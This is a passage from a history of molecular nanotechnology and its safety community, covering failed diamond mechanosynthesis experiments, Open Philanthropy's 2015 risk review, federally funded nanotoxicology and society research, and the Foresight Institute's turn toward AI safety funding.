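The roadmap called for the work to pay for itself through clean energy and medicine, starting with products such as sensors and catalysts that are valuable in small amounts. It called on governments and philanthropists to fund the long-term research because industry seldom could. No funder took on the whole plan. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone* (2014), the physicist said there was still no focused effort toward molecular manufacturing.

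### Diamond, then silicon

Freitas and Merkle meanwhile took a more direct route. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, begun in 2000, aimed to use mechanosynthesis to build a factory out of diamond and similar materials. According to the group's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the finished factory would turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products.

The fullest account of how the project went is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The plan had four steps: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures under program control, run many such operations at once, and build a factory. Freitas and Merkle expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030, but they did not complete the first step.

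Nearly all the published work was theoretical. One paper described simulations of a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage in which two germanium atoms held the carbon pair. The carbon bonded easily to the surface when the tool came down, but it often came off again when the tool pulled away, because removing it took less energy than leaving it there. The germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two such tools could also stick together if they met, which would be a problem in a factory containing billions of them.

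Smalley had predicted this kind of problem when he wrote about "sticky fingers". The simulations quantified it for a particular tool, which gave designers something specific to work on. In a later paper, the group reported that a more advanced simulation had placed the carbon correctly every time. titotal found this hard to believe, since it meant that the atoms always ended up in the higher-energy arrangement. Only an experiment could show whether the simulation was right.

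The Collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty was a skeptic who had debated the proposals in detail with one of their supporters in 2004. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* recounts that he said at a public debate in 2005 that nobody had done "a single mechanosynthesis experiment," because nobody had taken even the basic step of pulling a hydrogen atom off diamond. On silicon, however, a team had moved selected atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that a British research council had awarded Moriarty £1.53 million, then about $3 million, to try such experiments on diamond over five years.

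He gave up on diamond after about ten months. To know whether a tool has placed an atom, an experimenter has to see the surface before and after. Since the chemistry was to be driven by force, the team needed an atomic force microscope, which measures the push and pull between its needle and the atoms below. Diamond was extremely difficult to image this way, and the team got only a few poor pictures. Because they could not see the carbon atoms, the calculations about how best to place them were of no practical use.

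Moriarty's group switched to silicon, which is much easier to image, and used the needle to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth between two positions. This controlled chemical bonds mechanically, but it did not add any atoms or build anything. The Collaboration seems to have wound down in the early 2010s.

Zyvex also worked with silicon, using electricity instead of mechanical force. A page on the website of its successor, Zyvex Labs, describes nanotechnology as "almost certain" to arrive within twenty years. The company's actual work used a method that a University of Illinois group developed in the 1990s. Hydrogen atoms cover a silicon surface and keep it from reacting. A current from a probe tip knocks off selected hydrogen atoms, and other chemicals then react only with the exposed silicon. Australian researchers had used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places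 in a silicon crystal. In 2022 Zyvex Labs began selling a machine that draws lines less than a nanometer wide. The process is slow, but its precision makes it worthwhile for people who make experimental quantum devices.

### What was built instead

Between 2005 and 2026 researchers learned to make many atomically precise things. DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, uses short "staple" strands to fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape. In 2016 Stoddart, Jean-Pierre Sauvage and Bernard Feringa won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, including lifts, muscles and motors. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up a molecule, carries it to a new position and releases it when chemists change the acidity of the solution. Researchers can also now design proteins that do not exist in nature, which was the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan.

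| Achievement | What it does | What an assembler or nanofactory would also need |
|---|---|---|
| DNA origami | Forms chosen shapes with sites for attaching other molecules | A moving part that builds new objects on instruction |
| Synthetic molecular machines | Rotate, lift or move a molecule | Control over position in three dimensions, through long series of steps |
| Designed proteins | Fold into chosen shapes and bind to chosen molecules | A way to work together as a programmable tool that makes stiffer parts |
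| Atom-by-atom patterning | Moves, removes or adds selected atoms on a surface | Complex three-dimensional construction, and tools small enough to run by the billion |

The first three depend on chemists designing molecules that will behave as intended on their own. In DNA origami, the designer encodes the finished shape in the strands' sequences, so a new shape needs new strands. An assembler would use the same parts to build many different things. Surface patterning does follow outside instructions, but the machine holding the needle is vastly larger than what it makes. Nobody has yet made a molecular device that can build another one on instruction.

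Some of the advocates' dates have passed, including 2007, which Drexler had suggested to Gore for major applications, and the ten to fifteen years that CRN gave in early 2005. Berube's 50 years and Drexler's original estimate of under fifty years from 1986 have not run out. In January 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a well-organized effort might possibly produce nanofactories within ten years but that he did not expect it, and he was right.

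### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, had begun to look at the technology as a possible global catastrophic risk. The resulting 2015 review ranked weapons ahead of gray goo. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the scientific advisors who interviewed Drexler for the review.

Open Philanthropy talked at length with Drexler, Marblestone, Moriarty, Chris Phoenix and Richard Jones, but did not try to settle the technical arguments. It found no scientific consensus on whether APM was possible even in principle. Most of the five thought some form of it was plausible, but Moriarty expected it to work with only a few materials, and Jones doubted that Drexler's preferred route, from soft biological machines to hard ones, could work.

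They disagreed more about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial money and agreement on how to proceed. The others expected it to take longer. They all thought that an observer who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret. This meant that a funder could wait fairly safely.

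Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. It was unsure whether speeding up the research would do good or harm, and suspected that policy work would have little effect until people agreed that the machines were feasible. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe comparable to those that already existed for AI. His main suggestion was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of products, and to expand that range carefully.

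### The price of a first printer

In 2016 Marblestone and Drexler helped organize a workshop, partly funded by the US Department of Energy, on a more modest machine. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes it as a "molecular 3D printer" that would assemble itself in liquid, probably from DNA. Outside signals, such as pulses of light, would drive tiny motors that moved its working head about a nanometer at a time. The head would either hold a building block against the right spot or make that spot reactive, so that a block drifting past would stick there.

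Each block would contain a few hundred atoms, which would avoid much of the difficulty of handling single atoms. About a milligram of parts might yield a trillion printers that all follow the same signals. But each printer would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately, so it would be only an early step toward a nanofactory.

Marblestone thought substantial progress would require about $10 million for each of several laboratories over five years, or $50 million in all. Drexler estimated $10–20 million a year for three to five years, or $30–100 million in all. Neither estimate covered a nanofactory. Both wanted several groups to attempt each part, because any one laboratory might well fail.

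The workshop also showed why it is hard to win support for such a machine. Most participants decided that chemists could probably use other methods, such as self-assembly, to make a first printer's useful products more easily. But they thought the demonstration alone would cause excitement, and an Energy Department official suggested that a prototype could probably get funding. The department later supported some small projects on atomically precise manufacturing, but no such printer has appeared.

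### A stall imagined in advance

One group in the community, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), had already considered how the technology might stall. Its scenario *A Goal Postponed*, apparently written around 2007, was one of a set meant to help people discuss policy. CRN stressed that the scenarios were not predictions.

In the scenario, by 2018 laboratories routinely make objects containing billions of precisely placed atoms, and these sell so well that scientists lose interest in molecular machines that build other machines. Officials gradually redefine "molecular nanotechnology" to mean whatever their programs are already doing. The Nanofactory Collaboration keeps making progress but can't raise money, and each delay makes money harder to find. In 2022 it finally announces a complete design for a nanofactory, and most people respond that they have heard it all before.

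CRN was right that the Collaboration would run short of money and that most scientists would work on something else, but it was far too optimistic about the technology. It imagined DNA structures 10 microns across by 2013, but in 2014 Marblestone said that researchers were working at a few tens of nanometers, hundreds of times smaller. In the scenario, the Collaboration adds carbon atoms to diamond by 2012 and makes a small piece of diamond in 2018, but Moriarty had stopped trying long before then. Even when the advocates deliberately imagined a disappointment, they assumed that most of the chemistry would go well.

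### Why the machines did not appear

The experiments on diamond are the best evidence that the engineering was simply very hard. An able experimenter had a multi-year grant to do them, and the project failed at the imaging stage. By 2016 Drexler himself knew of no promising way to reach atomically precise manufacturing with scanning probes and molecular tools. Individual reactions were difficult and unreliable, and one irreversible mistake in a long series could ruin the product. The control equipment was also far too bulky to run in large numbers.

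Jones thought the field as a whole progressed slowly mainly because the science was difficult. A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online discussion, pointed out more specifically that atoms come in fixed sizes and bond only at certain angles, which leaves few possible shapes for very small machines. None of this proves that a nanofactory is impossible, and the 2006 committee found no physical law against one, but it does suggest that the advocates badly underestimated how much basic science was missing. The evidence for this is much stronger for diamond than for the biological route, which nobody has tried on the scale that Marblestone and Drexler recommended.

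Many advocates blame a lack of funding. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2007 roadmap and later led Foresight, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established researchers captured the nanotechnology budget and then used their position to shut out the people whose idea had attracted it. The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* likewise complained that virtually all the federal money had gone to "far more mundane nanoscale research." Freitas and Merkle (2008) used the same argument against Jones in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, a letter to *IEEE Spectrum* about his critical article there. They described several of the problems he raised as challenges, "not showstoppers," and wrote that diamond machinery had received "zero years, not 15 years" of intense research.

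The 2015 federal budget gave the national nanotechnology program more than $1.5 billion, while IMM's revenue in 2013 was $2,194. Marblestone's $50 million would have been about three percent of the program's 2015 budget, so the government could easily have afforded to find out whether a molecular printer would work. Even Christian Schafmeister, a chemist whose rigid molecular building blocks would have suited the printer and might also make good catalysts, had trouble getting grants.

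Hall's account does not easily explain why other countries didn't build assemblers either. According to the 2006 review, Japan and the European Union were each spending about as much on nanoscale research as the United States, and the NanoBusiness Alliance had no influence over their budgets. They may have copied American priorities, but it seems more likely that their scientists looked at the same proposals and also judged that other work would produce results sooner. Some of the mainstream money also paid for research on DNA and scanning probes, which the advocates needed. Lack of money is a good explanation for why nobody tried the printer, but a larger budget would not necessarily have produced a nanofactory by now.

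The explanation in CRN's scenario, that partial successes drew interest away from the larger goal, fits only some of the facts. The 2016 workshop supports it, since participants could think of few uses for a first printer that self-assembly didn't already cover. Each improvement in self-assembly makes a crude printer less attractive, even if a mature one would eventually do far more. But the explanation doesn't fit most of the people who developed DNA origami and molecular motors, who were working on problems in their own fields and had never set out to build a nanofactory. Marblestone thought the incentives of academic science explained much of this, because researchers need results they can publish soon, whereas building a factory requires many groups to work backward from a shared design.

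The commentator Mitchell Porter suggested in 2025 that the community's caution had also held it back. The people designing the machines came from a group that had from the start described such machines as a threat to human survival, and Porter suspected that this made the designers hesitant to seek backers. Porter contrasted them with the AI companies of 2025, which raised huge sums while warning that their products might cause human extinction.

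The advocates showed little sign of hesitation. They asked Congress for a study that would include a research agenda, recruited national laboratories for a roadmap, and complained in public about their lack of funds. The fears probably did more harm by putting off other people. Marblestone, who said he was no expert on the history, believed that many scientists avoided the field because association with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could damage their careers. But the 2007 roadmap presented the technology as a source of clean energy and better medicine, and it still did not attract a large program. AI companies had a product that customers could try. The advocates did not, and investors might have overlooked the talk of gray goo if they had seen a working device.

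The difficulty of the chemistry therefore probably explains most of the delay, and it made the other problems worse. If a few simple mechanosynthesis experiments had worked in the 1990s, funding would have been easier to find and the warnings would have been harder to dismiss. Funders' choices explain why so little is known about the biological route, where $50 million might have produced a much clearer answer.

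### The position in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory, and there is little sign of a public program whose stated goal is to build one. Drexler said in 2022 that people were still making the tools needed for the next stage, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. In 2023, titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

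A few people are still working on molecular nanotechnology. *Nanofactory Roadmap* (Freitas and Merkle, 2006), a web page updated in May 2025, lists three planning reports, each dated both 2025 and a year from 2008 to 2010. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company with ties to a banknote printer, holds patents on mechanosynthesis that name Freitas and Merkle as inventors. A reader of titotal's article counted at least two private firms pursuing the idea, and possibly a third, Atomic Machines. But Atomic Machines describes its products as micromachines, which are far larger than molecules. Private companies publish little about work in progress, so their results may be better than outsiders know.

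AI has helped most with proteins. AI systems can now predict the folded structures of a great many natural proteins, which nobody could do in 1981, and help design new ones. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with the AI system AlphaFold. Anyone trying to build Drexler's first generation of machines, or the molecular printer, would now have much better design tools than he had.

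Progress toward hard machines may benefit less from AI. titotal expected AI to speed up some calculations and perhaps help operate microscopes, but thought that preparing samples and working out why an experiment had failed would remain slow. AI has improved enough since 2023 that the estimated speedup for calculations is probably too low. But Moriarty's team already had plenty of calculations to work from, and stopped because it could not get a clear picture of the diamond.

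## Government-funded research on nanotechnology's risks and ethics, 2001–2016

While advocates of molecular manufacturing were trying to get their machines studied, the federal government was funding other people to study the dangers of nanotechnology. Most were toxicologists, environmental engineers, philosophers or social scientists at universities, and few had come to the subject through Foresight. They measured the hazards of nanomaterials, which companies were already selling.

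This work began inside the NNI. In September 2000 the National Science Foundation (NSF) held a two-day workshop on how nanotechnology might affect society, and a report followed in 2001. The report covered economic, medical, environmental, legal and ethical effects over periods from three years to more than twenty, according to the Foresight Institute's *NSET releases report on societal implications of nanotechnology*. In a paper for the workshop, the science-policy scholars Crow and Sarewitz complained that hardly anyone tried to link innovation with the work of responding to its effects. Michael Crow became president of Arizona State University in 2002, and the university later built a research center around much the same idea.

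### A grant for "cascading effects"

In August 2003 the NSF gave $1.35 million to a team at the University of South Carolina led by the philosopher Davis Baird. *University of South Carolina Gets Nanoscience*, a trade-press report, called the grant one of the largest the agency had ever made for studying the consequences of an emerging science.

Of all the federal projects, this one came closest to the MNT safety community's original worry. One of its four research areas was the risk of "cascading effects," which the team planned to explore through analogies with genetic engineering, according to the grant's abstract on the website Grantome. Runaway replication would be one such effect, but the abstract does not mention replicators. The other three areas were how scientists understand the nanoscale, how they and artists picture it, and how they communicate with the public.

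Later grants had even less to do with replicators. The NSF's next award to South Carolina was $1.4 million for research on images of nanotechnology. In 2008 David Berube, who had moved from South Carolina to North Carolina State University, received another $1.4 million to study how the public interprets information about health risks, according to EHS Today's *Grant to Support Study of Public Perception of Nanotechnology Health Risks* (2008).

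Christine Peterson attended a nanoethics conference in South Carolina in 2005 and posted her impressions on the Foresight Institute's website. She met very few nanotechnologists there, and people kept confusing molecular manufacturing with gray goo. A few speakers admitted that ethicists might have a conflict of interest because they took money from the agencies whose technology they were supposed to question.

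### Buckyballs and fish

The first large toxicology effort was at Rice University, where Smalley worked. In 2001 the NSF funded the Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology there, mainly to develop uses such as water filters and cancer treatments. Its director, the chemist Vicki Colvin, and the environmental engineer Mark Wiesner wanted to study hazards too. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007) quotes Colvin on her surprise in 2002 at finding no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials, in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year.

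Many of Colvin and Wiesner's colleagues were hostile. They thought talking about toxic particles would frighten the public and cost the field its funding, and some tried to keep the two from speaking at meetings. Smalley, who had helped set up the center, disliked this part of its work. He had made the same complaint about Drexler's replicators, which he considered impossible, but his fear for public support extended to other dangers too. Between 2000 and 2004 the federal program spent about half a percent of its budget on the implications of engineered nanoparticles, and most of that went to Rice.

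Colvin answered that, without data, calling the materials safe was as speculative as calling them dangerous. The first data concerned buckyballs, the best-known fullerenes. Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist in Dallas, added some from Rice University to water holding largemouth bass and, after two to four days, found signs of damage to the fishes' gills and brains.

Colvin took her name off the study before Oberdörster published it in 2004. Colvin said she thought the evidence was too thin, and pointed out that companies did not generally sell uncoated buckyballs. Oberdörster instead recalled Colvin saying that a finding of toxicity would endanger her research.

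A toxic solvent may have contributed to the damage in the experiment. The Rice chemists had used it to get the buckyballs into water, and some had stayed trapped inside clumps of them. Oberdörster then tried stirring buckyballs into water for days without the solvent, which was closer to what might happen in a lake.

### Safety by design

In her own experiments, Colvin asked which kinds of buckyball were most toxic, and why. She and her student Christie Sayes exposed cells in laboratory dishes to several versions that differed only in what was attached to the surface. Attaching pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms made the molecules far less toxic.

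This became the standard example of what Colvin called "safety by design." Researchers measure how a material's structure affects its toxicity, then use the results to make the material safer before it becomes a product. They can also use the results to make a particle more toxic, so that it is better at killing cancer cells.

The new name changed how other chemists received the work. They had seen toxicology as a matter for regulators, but adjusting a molecule's surface was chemistry, and they could build careers on it. Smalley came to like the idea. But toxicologists asked how Colvin could know that a material was safe, and worried that engineers trying to make safe materials would tend to conclude that they had succeeded.

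The Foresight Guidelines had also called for designers to build in safety, but Colvin could test a coating and publish a result that other laboratories could check.

### Wetlands in boxes

Tests on cells in a dish turned out to be a poor guide to what happens outdoors. In 2008 Wiesner, by then at Duke University, started the Center for Environmental Implications of NanoTechnology with partners at several other universities and funding from the NSF and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Campus Technology's *Duke U Wins $15 Million Grant Renewal for Nanomaterial Research* (2013) reported the renewal that brought the center's funding to $30 million over ten years.

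The center's main tool was the mesocosm, an outdoor enclosure of water, soil, plants and animals that approximates a freshwater wetland. According to *Ten Years In, What Has CEINT Taught Us?*, a Duke article by Volborth, the researchers first tried to rank materials by running many quick laboratory tests, but the mesocosms produced different results. Fresh silver nanoparticles, for example, poison many aquatic organisms, but in the environment they can turn into silver sulfide, which is much less dangerous.

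The dose also mattered. An engineer proposed adding silver at ten parts per million, which he could easily measure. This shocked the ecologists, who were used to parts per billion. The first experiment killed nearly everything in the enclosure. In a later one, the team came closer to real pollution by adding 70 parts per billion once a week for nine months.

After ten years, Wiesner said the center had found nothing "uniquely 'nano' about toxicity." Where researchers had seen harm, either the material was already toxic in larger pieces, the dose was unrealistically high, or the test had used cell cultures instead of whole organisms. Small size could change where a material went and how much of it reached an animal, but it did not make harmless substances poisonous. Wiesner concluded that governments should regulate specific materials, such as silver, rather than nanomaterials as a class.

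This reassuring answer is more credible because it came from people who had pressed for research on the danger. They also still had work to do afterward. Some of the Duke researchers applied their methods to tiny plastic particles and found that zebrafish pass these on to their offspring.

### Anticipatory governance

The NSF paid separately for research on nanotechnology and society. It committed $14.3 million over five years, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). Arizona State received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara $5 million, each for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, and the rest went to South Carolina and Harvard. In 2010 the NSF renewed both centers for another five years, with $6.5 million for Arizona State and $6.1 million for Santa Barbara, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study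 nanotechnology, society*.

David Guston, the political scientist who directed the Arizona center, called its approach anticipatory governance. He defined it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible." CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012) divides the work into foresight, engagement and integration. For foresight, researchers wrote scenarios about plausible uses of nanotechnology. Engagement meant discussing these uses with the public, and integration meant bringing social scientists together with laboratory researchers while the research was under way.

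The Santa Barbara center used the engagement part of this method when it held public discussions of nanotechnology for health and human enhancement. According to UCSB's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, participants were less concerned about medical risks, which the organizers had thought might worry them, than about whether poor people would get a fair share of the benefits and whether there would be fair procedures for dealing with problems. A company or agency could use that information to decide how to introduce a treatment, but many of the treatments did not exist, so the discussions had no decision to influence yet.

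Integration was harder to assess. The Arizona center reported that talking with social scientists could lead laboratory researchers to make "more reflexive decisions," meaning they examined their own assumptions more. But the center was evaluating its own influence, and more reflexive decisions are not necessarily safer.

The centers could be as speculative as the MNT advocates. In 2006 Guston told Physics Today that a brain implant the size of a sugar cube would "soon" hold everything in the Library of Congress, but twenty years later no such implant exists.

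### From "if" to "then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethicists were far too willing to believe such forecasts. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described a typical argument, using an example he attributed to CRN. It starts with a condition, "if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years," and moves to a consequence, "then we must prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy." People are soon discussing the new economy without asking about the "if."

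His main practical objection was that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, so worrying about thought-controlled machines leaves less for deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes were already changing patients' moods. He also distinguished what physics allows from what people can build, and the step from one to the other was the weak point in Drexler's case.

Nordmann also accused futurists of reversing the burden of proof. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that since nobody could be sure human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away, it was important to consider that it might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann thought this treated a lack of certainty as a reason for belief. But people can consider a possibility without believing in it, and AI has since advanced so far that this one was clearly worth considering.

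The argument works well against molecular manufacturing and badly against AI. Nordmann suggested that a vision of the future could be recognized as a reasonable extrapolation if it was the basis for research that somebody was already funding. Molecular manufacturing mostly failed that test, but very little AI research in 2007 aimed at human-level machines, so the test would probably have dismissed both. A better test would also take into account how bad the outcome could be, since a severe enough danger can justify some preparation even if it is unlikely.

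Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, later offered a compromise. He thought speculation could help people reflect on future technology, as long as they were clear about how little they knew and did not call it applied ethics.

Before Nordmann, the philosopher Chris MacDonald had made a similar argument in the magazine *The Scientist*. His article *Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not* said that the promise of machines that turn grass clippings into beef and the fear of machines that eat everything both obscured the issues that mattered.

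In *Time and Nanotech*, Chris Phoenix of CRN replied that almost everything in the essay was right. He agreed that existing ethical tools could handle near-term nanotechnology and that nobody should confuse it with molecular manufacturing, but he did not think this was a reason to ignore molecular manufacturing. Scientists could not rule it out, he wrote, and a system only a little better than a ribosome could transform several fields, so planning had to start early.

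Phoenix had the stronger argument in principle, because a society can work on two problems at once. The New Atlantis described CRN in 2007 as a "two-man operation," so CRN was diverting few people from toxicology. Nordmann's complaint applied better to the many academics writing about human enhancement. But knowing that "we can't rule it out" isn't enough to decide how much planning is worth funding, or what the planners should do while they wait.

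### The end of the society centers

Both society centers closed in 2016 because their NSF funding term ended. The Arizona center held a three-day final event in May for about 110 people, and the Santa Barbara center shut at the end of the summer. The federal program had already begun to emphasize getting products to market, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013), but there is no sign that this caused the closures.

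Over eleven years, the Santa Barbara center produced nearly 400 publications and trained about 200 people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. Some later worked in universities, government agencies and companies. The two centers' main grants totaled about $24 million, or a tenth of a percent of the roughly $24 billion that the federal government had spent on nanotechnology since 2001.

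At Arizona State, the work continued under a broader name. *Final Gathering of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society*, a report by Bell, a partner from the science museums, mentions a new School for the Future of Innovation in Society and a companion institute. Guston had also become founding editor of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which began in 2014. Responsible innovation extends the aims of anticipatory governance to any new technology, so its researchers did not depend on interest in nanotechnology.

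Government agencies kept some of the expertise. The historian Cyrus Mody told Physics Today in 2013 that the EPA had a solid group working on nanoscience that might not have existed without the federal program. The EPA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also took up the Duke center's idea of "functional assays." These are intermediate tests, such as measuring how readily a particle sticks to a surface, that help predict how the particle will behave in a complicated environment.

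### Whether a nearer hazard helped

The toxicologists clearly benefited from having a hazard they could measure. They could publish results, correct mistakes and move on to another pollutant. It was also plain which agencies should care, since silver in rivers was already the EPA's responsibility.

But it doesn't explain the society centers, which got $24 million largely to study public opinion, history, economics and possible futures. They were better protected than the MNT safety community mainly because they belonged to the federal program. Officials could approve their grants without accepting that assemblers were feasible. Belonging to the program also created the conflict of interest that speakers had admitted to in South Carolina, and the centers lasted only as long as the NSF kept funding them.

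A real hazard did much less to make companies cooperate. The EPA set up a voluntary program for companies to share information about their nanomaterials, but few took part. In *Is the Window Closing?*, a March 2009 post for the Environmental Defense Fund, Denison blamed the low participation partly on advisers who told companies not to hand over data or do any testing the law did not require. He quoted one as saying, "Don't test yourself out of a product."

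The EPA's program attracted few volunteers even though, unlike the Foresight Guidelines, it had a regulator behind it and dealt with existing products and manufacturers. In its final recommendations in 2016, the Santa Barbara center reported that people in the nanomaterials industry saw the risks as fairly high but strongly disliked regulation. It concluded that this put workers in danger and that voluntary measures were probably no longer enough.

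## Where the organizations and people went, 2001–2026

Members of the MNT safety community mostly moved on to other subjects, at different times and for different reasons. The Foresight Institute survived by taking on other technologies, and its largest expense in 2024 was a program on AI safety. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) gradually became inactive around the end of the 2000s. Drexler moved to Oxford and wrote about AI, while Merkle and Freitas went on designing molecular tools. By then, some of the community's arguments had reached AI safety through two younger writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who both feared nanotechnology around the turn of the century.

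### The appeal after September 11

In December 2001 Drexler, still Foresight's chairman, wrote to members to ask for money. His letter drew six lessons from the September 11 attacks. The first was that people who abuse technology, "from airliners to anthrax," were unlikely to stop before full nanotechnology arrived. The second was to hurry, because the longer responsible developers waited, the cheaper and easier to hide a dangerous project would become. The third was that openness is the safest strategy. His example was the passengers on the fourth hijacked plane, who had shared information and acted without waiting for the authorities.

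The other three lessons led to the request for help. They were that nobody had an excuse for failing to plan, that governments were bad at planning for emergencies, and that the work therefore fell to Foresight's members. Members could volunteer or introduce useful contacts, but the "most urgent" need was cash or stock. An anonymous member had promised to match new gifts up to $35,000 through January 2002.

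The attacks were evidence that some people would use a powerful technology to kill as many others as they could. They were much weaker evidence for the policies in the letter, all of which Foresight had favored before September 11. The hijackings do not show that faster development of nanotechnology is safer. The letter's praise of openness also fits poorly with the limits on access in the Foresight Guidelines.

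Drexler told Foresight members that the Guidelines "primarily address accidents" and that it was time to start seriously on the harder problem of deliberate abuse, which might take decades. The matching offer would bring in at most $70,000, perhaps enough for one researcher for a year.

The letter also told donors that a "nanotechnology boom" was beginning and that much of the private money was going directly toward molecular manufacturing, though most of it went to nanomaterials and other nearer-term products. Members heard both that the danger was growing and that the technology was close, and each claim made a gift seem more urgent.

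### Foresight looks for a wider purpose

By early 2005 Scott Mize was Foresight's president, and Drexler chaired only its advisory board. Mize told Rawstern in an interview that the institute had spent several months overhauling its mission. It would now concentrate on the "Foresight Nanotechnology Challenges," a list of problems such as clean energy, clean water and health that any kind of nanotechnology might help solve. Molecular manufacturing would contribute in the long run.

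Mize thought gray goo was decades away even as a technical possibility, and considered global warming, pandemics, poverty, nuclear proliferation and terrorism far more pressing. This did not strictly contradict Drexler's appeal, which was about deliberate abuse, but it was a noticeable change in emphasis for members who had given money in 2001 to prevent a nanotechnological September 11. Mize mostly warned about competition, fearing that Asian countries would invest in advanced nanotechnology while the United States did not.

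From 2005 to 2008 Foresight published a weekly digest on the Challenges. In January 2010, under its president J. Storrs Hall, the institute held a conference on how molecular manufacturing might speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and vice versa. Looking back over twenty years, Hall wrote that nanotechnology was "shaping up differently from the neat visions" of 1989.

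AI had been part of Foresight's program from the start. *Engines of Creation* discussed machines that would automate engineering design, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. According to the Foresight Institute's history, the first post on its blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on how to build an AI that could rewrite its own source code. The paper was Yudkowsky's. An undated page on the institute's website, *what foresight is about*, acknowledges how much it has in common with newer institutes that have "singularity" in their names. (The singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machines smarter than people take over technological progress.)

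So the institute did not have to disown its past to talk about AI. But for most of the 2010s it was too small to do much about either subject. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a collection of its tax filings, gives figures from 2010 onward:

| Years | Income per year | Spending per year | Total pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $137,000–183,000 | $131,000–155,000 | $12,000 in 2012 |
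| 2013 | $814,000 | $209,000 | $10,000 |
| 2014–2016 | $173,000–279,000 | $256,000–403,000 | $68,000–153,000 |
| 2017–2020 | $430,000–513,000 | $403,000–479,000 | $166,000–212,000 |
| 2021–2023 | $1.6–3.6 million | $1.0–2.6 million | $229,000–656,000 |
| 2024 | $9.4 million | $3.7 million | $887,000 |

The Foresight Institute reported no employees on its tax return for 2013. Its only salary expense was $10,000 for Peterson, whom it listed as past president. It spent $79,000 on conferences and other educational programs, $44,000 on policy research and education, and $23,000 on prizes. The policy money also paid for helping draw up international standards for nanotechnology, so less than $44,000 went to the dangers of molecular manufacturing. At that time the National Science Foundation was giving the two university centers on nanotechnology and society about $2.5 million a year.

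Large gifts in 2013 let Foresight hire again, but over the next three years it spent $292,000 more than it took in. Under Julia Bossmann, president from 2016, it held events on blockchain and workshops on AI for scientific progress and AI for atomic precision. The AI workshops were at least partly about using AI to achieve Foresight's original goal of molecular nanotechnology. In 2017 the institute also began a fellowship program for researchers whose work it considered undervalued.

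### An AI safety funder

Allison Duettmann, Foresight's research director, became its president in 2020. Under her, Foresight's income tripled in 2021 and kept rising. In 2024 it was 68 times what it had been in 2010, without adjusting for inflation.

Most of the new money was for subjects other than nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute's audited accounts (2026), its AI safety program cost $1.52 million in 2024, or 41 percent of its spending. That was more than the institute's whole income in any year from 2010 to 2020. Foresight spent $33,000 on awards of all kinds. At the end of the year it held $1.42 million that donors had reserved for AI safety and $2.03 million for an endowment for whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer). It held $422,000 for the Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology.

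Nearly half of the year's income, $4.5 million, was donated in cryptocurrency. Donors restricted all but $17,000 of this to AI safety and the endowment, so Foresight could not spend the restricted money on molecular manufacturing. The institute had long been interested in AI, but donors made AI safety its main expense.

Foresight still makes grants for molecular nanotechnology. The institute offers about $3 million a year in total, according to a call reproduced on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Grants usually range from $10,000 to $100,000, with larger amounts for AI safety and smaller ones for nanotechnology and research on aging. Grantees can meet at workshops in Berlin or San Francisco, and those with eligible projects can use Foresight's computers.

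The mission has become correspondingly broad. The 2024 accounts list nanotechnology alongside AI, brain-computer interfaces, space exploration and cryptocurrency commerce. The version in Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute*, a profile the institute manages itself, names no technology and describes Foresight as supporting science "too ambitious or interdisciplinary for legacy institutions." That description would have fit the institute in 1986, but it doesn't mention the machines that Drexler and Peterson founded it to prepare for.

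### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

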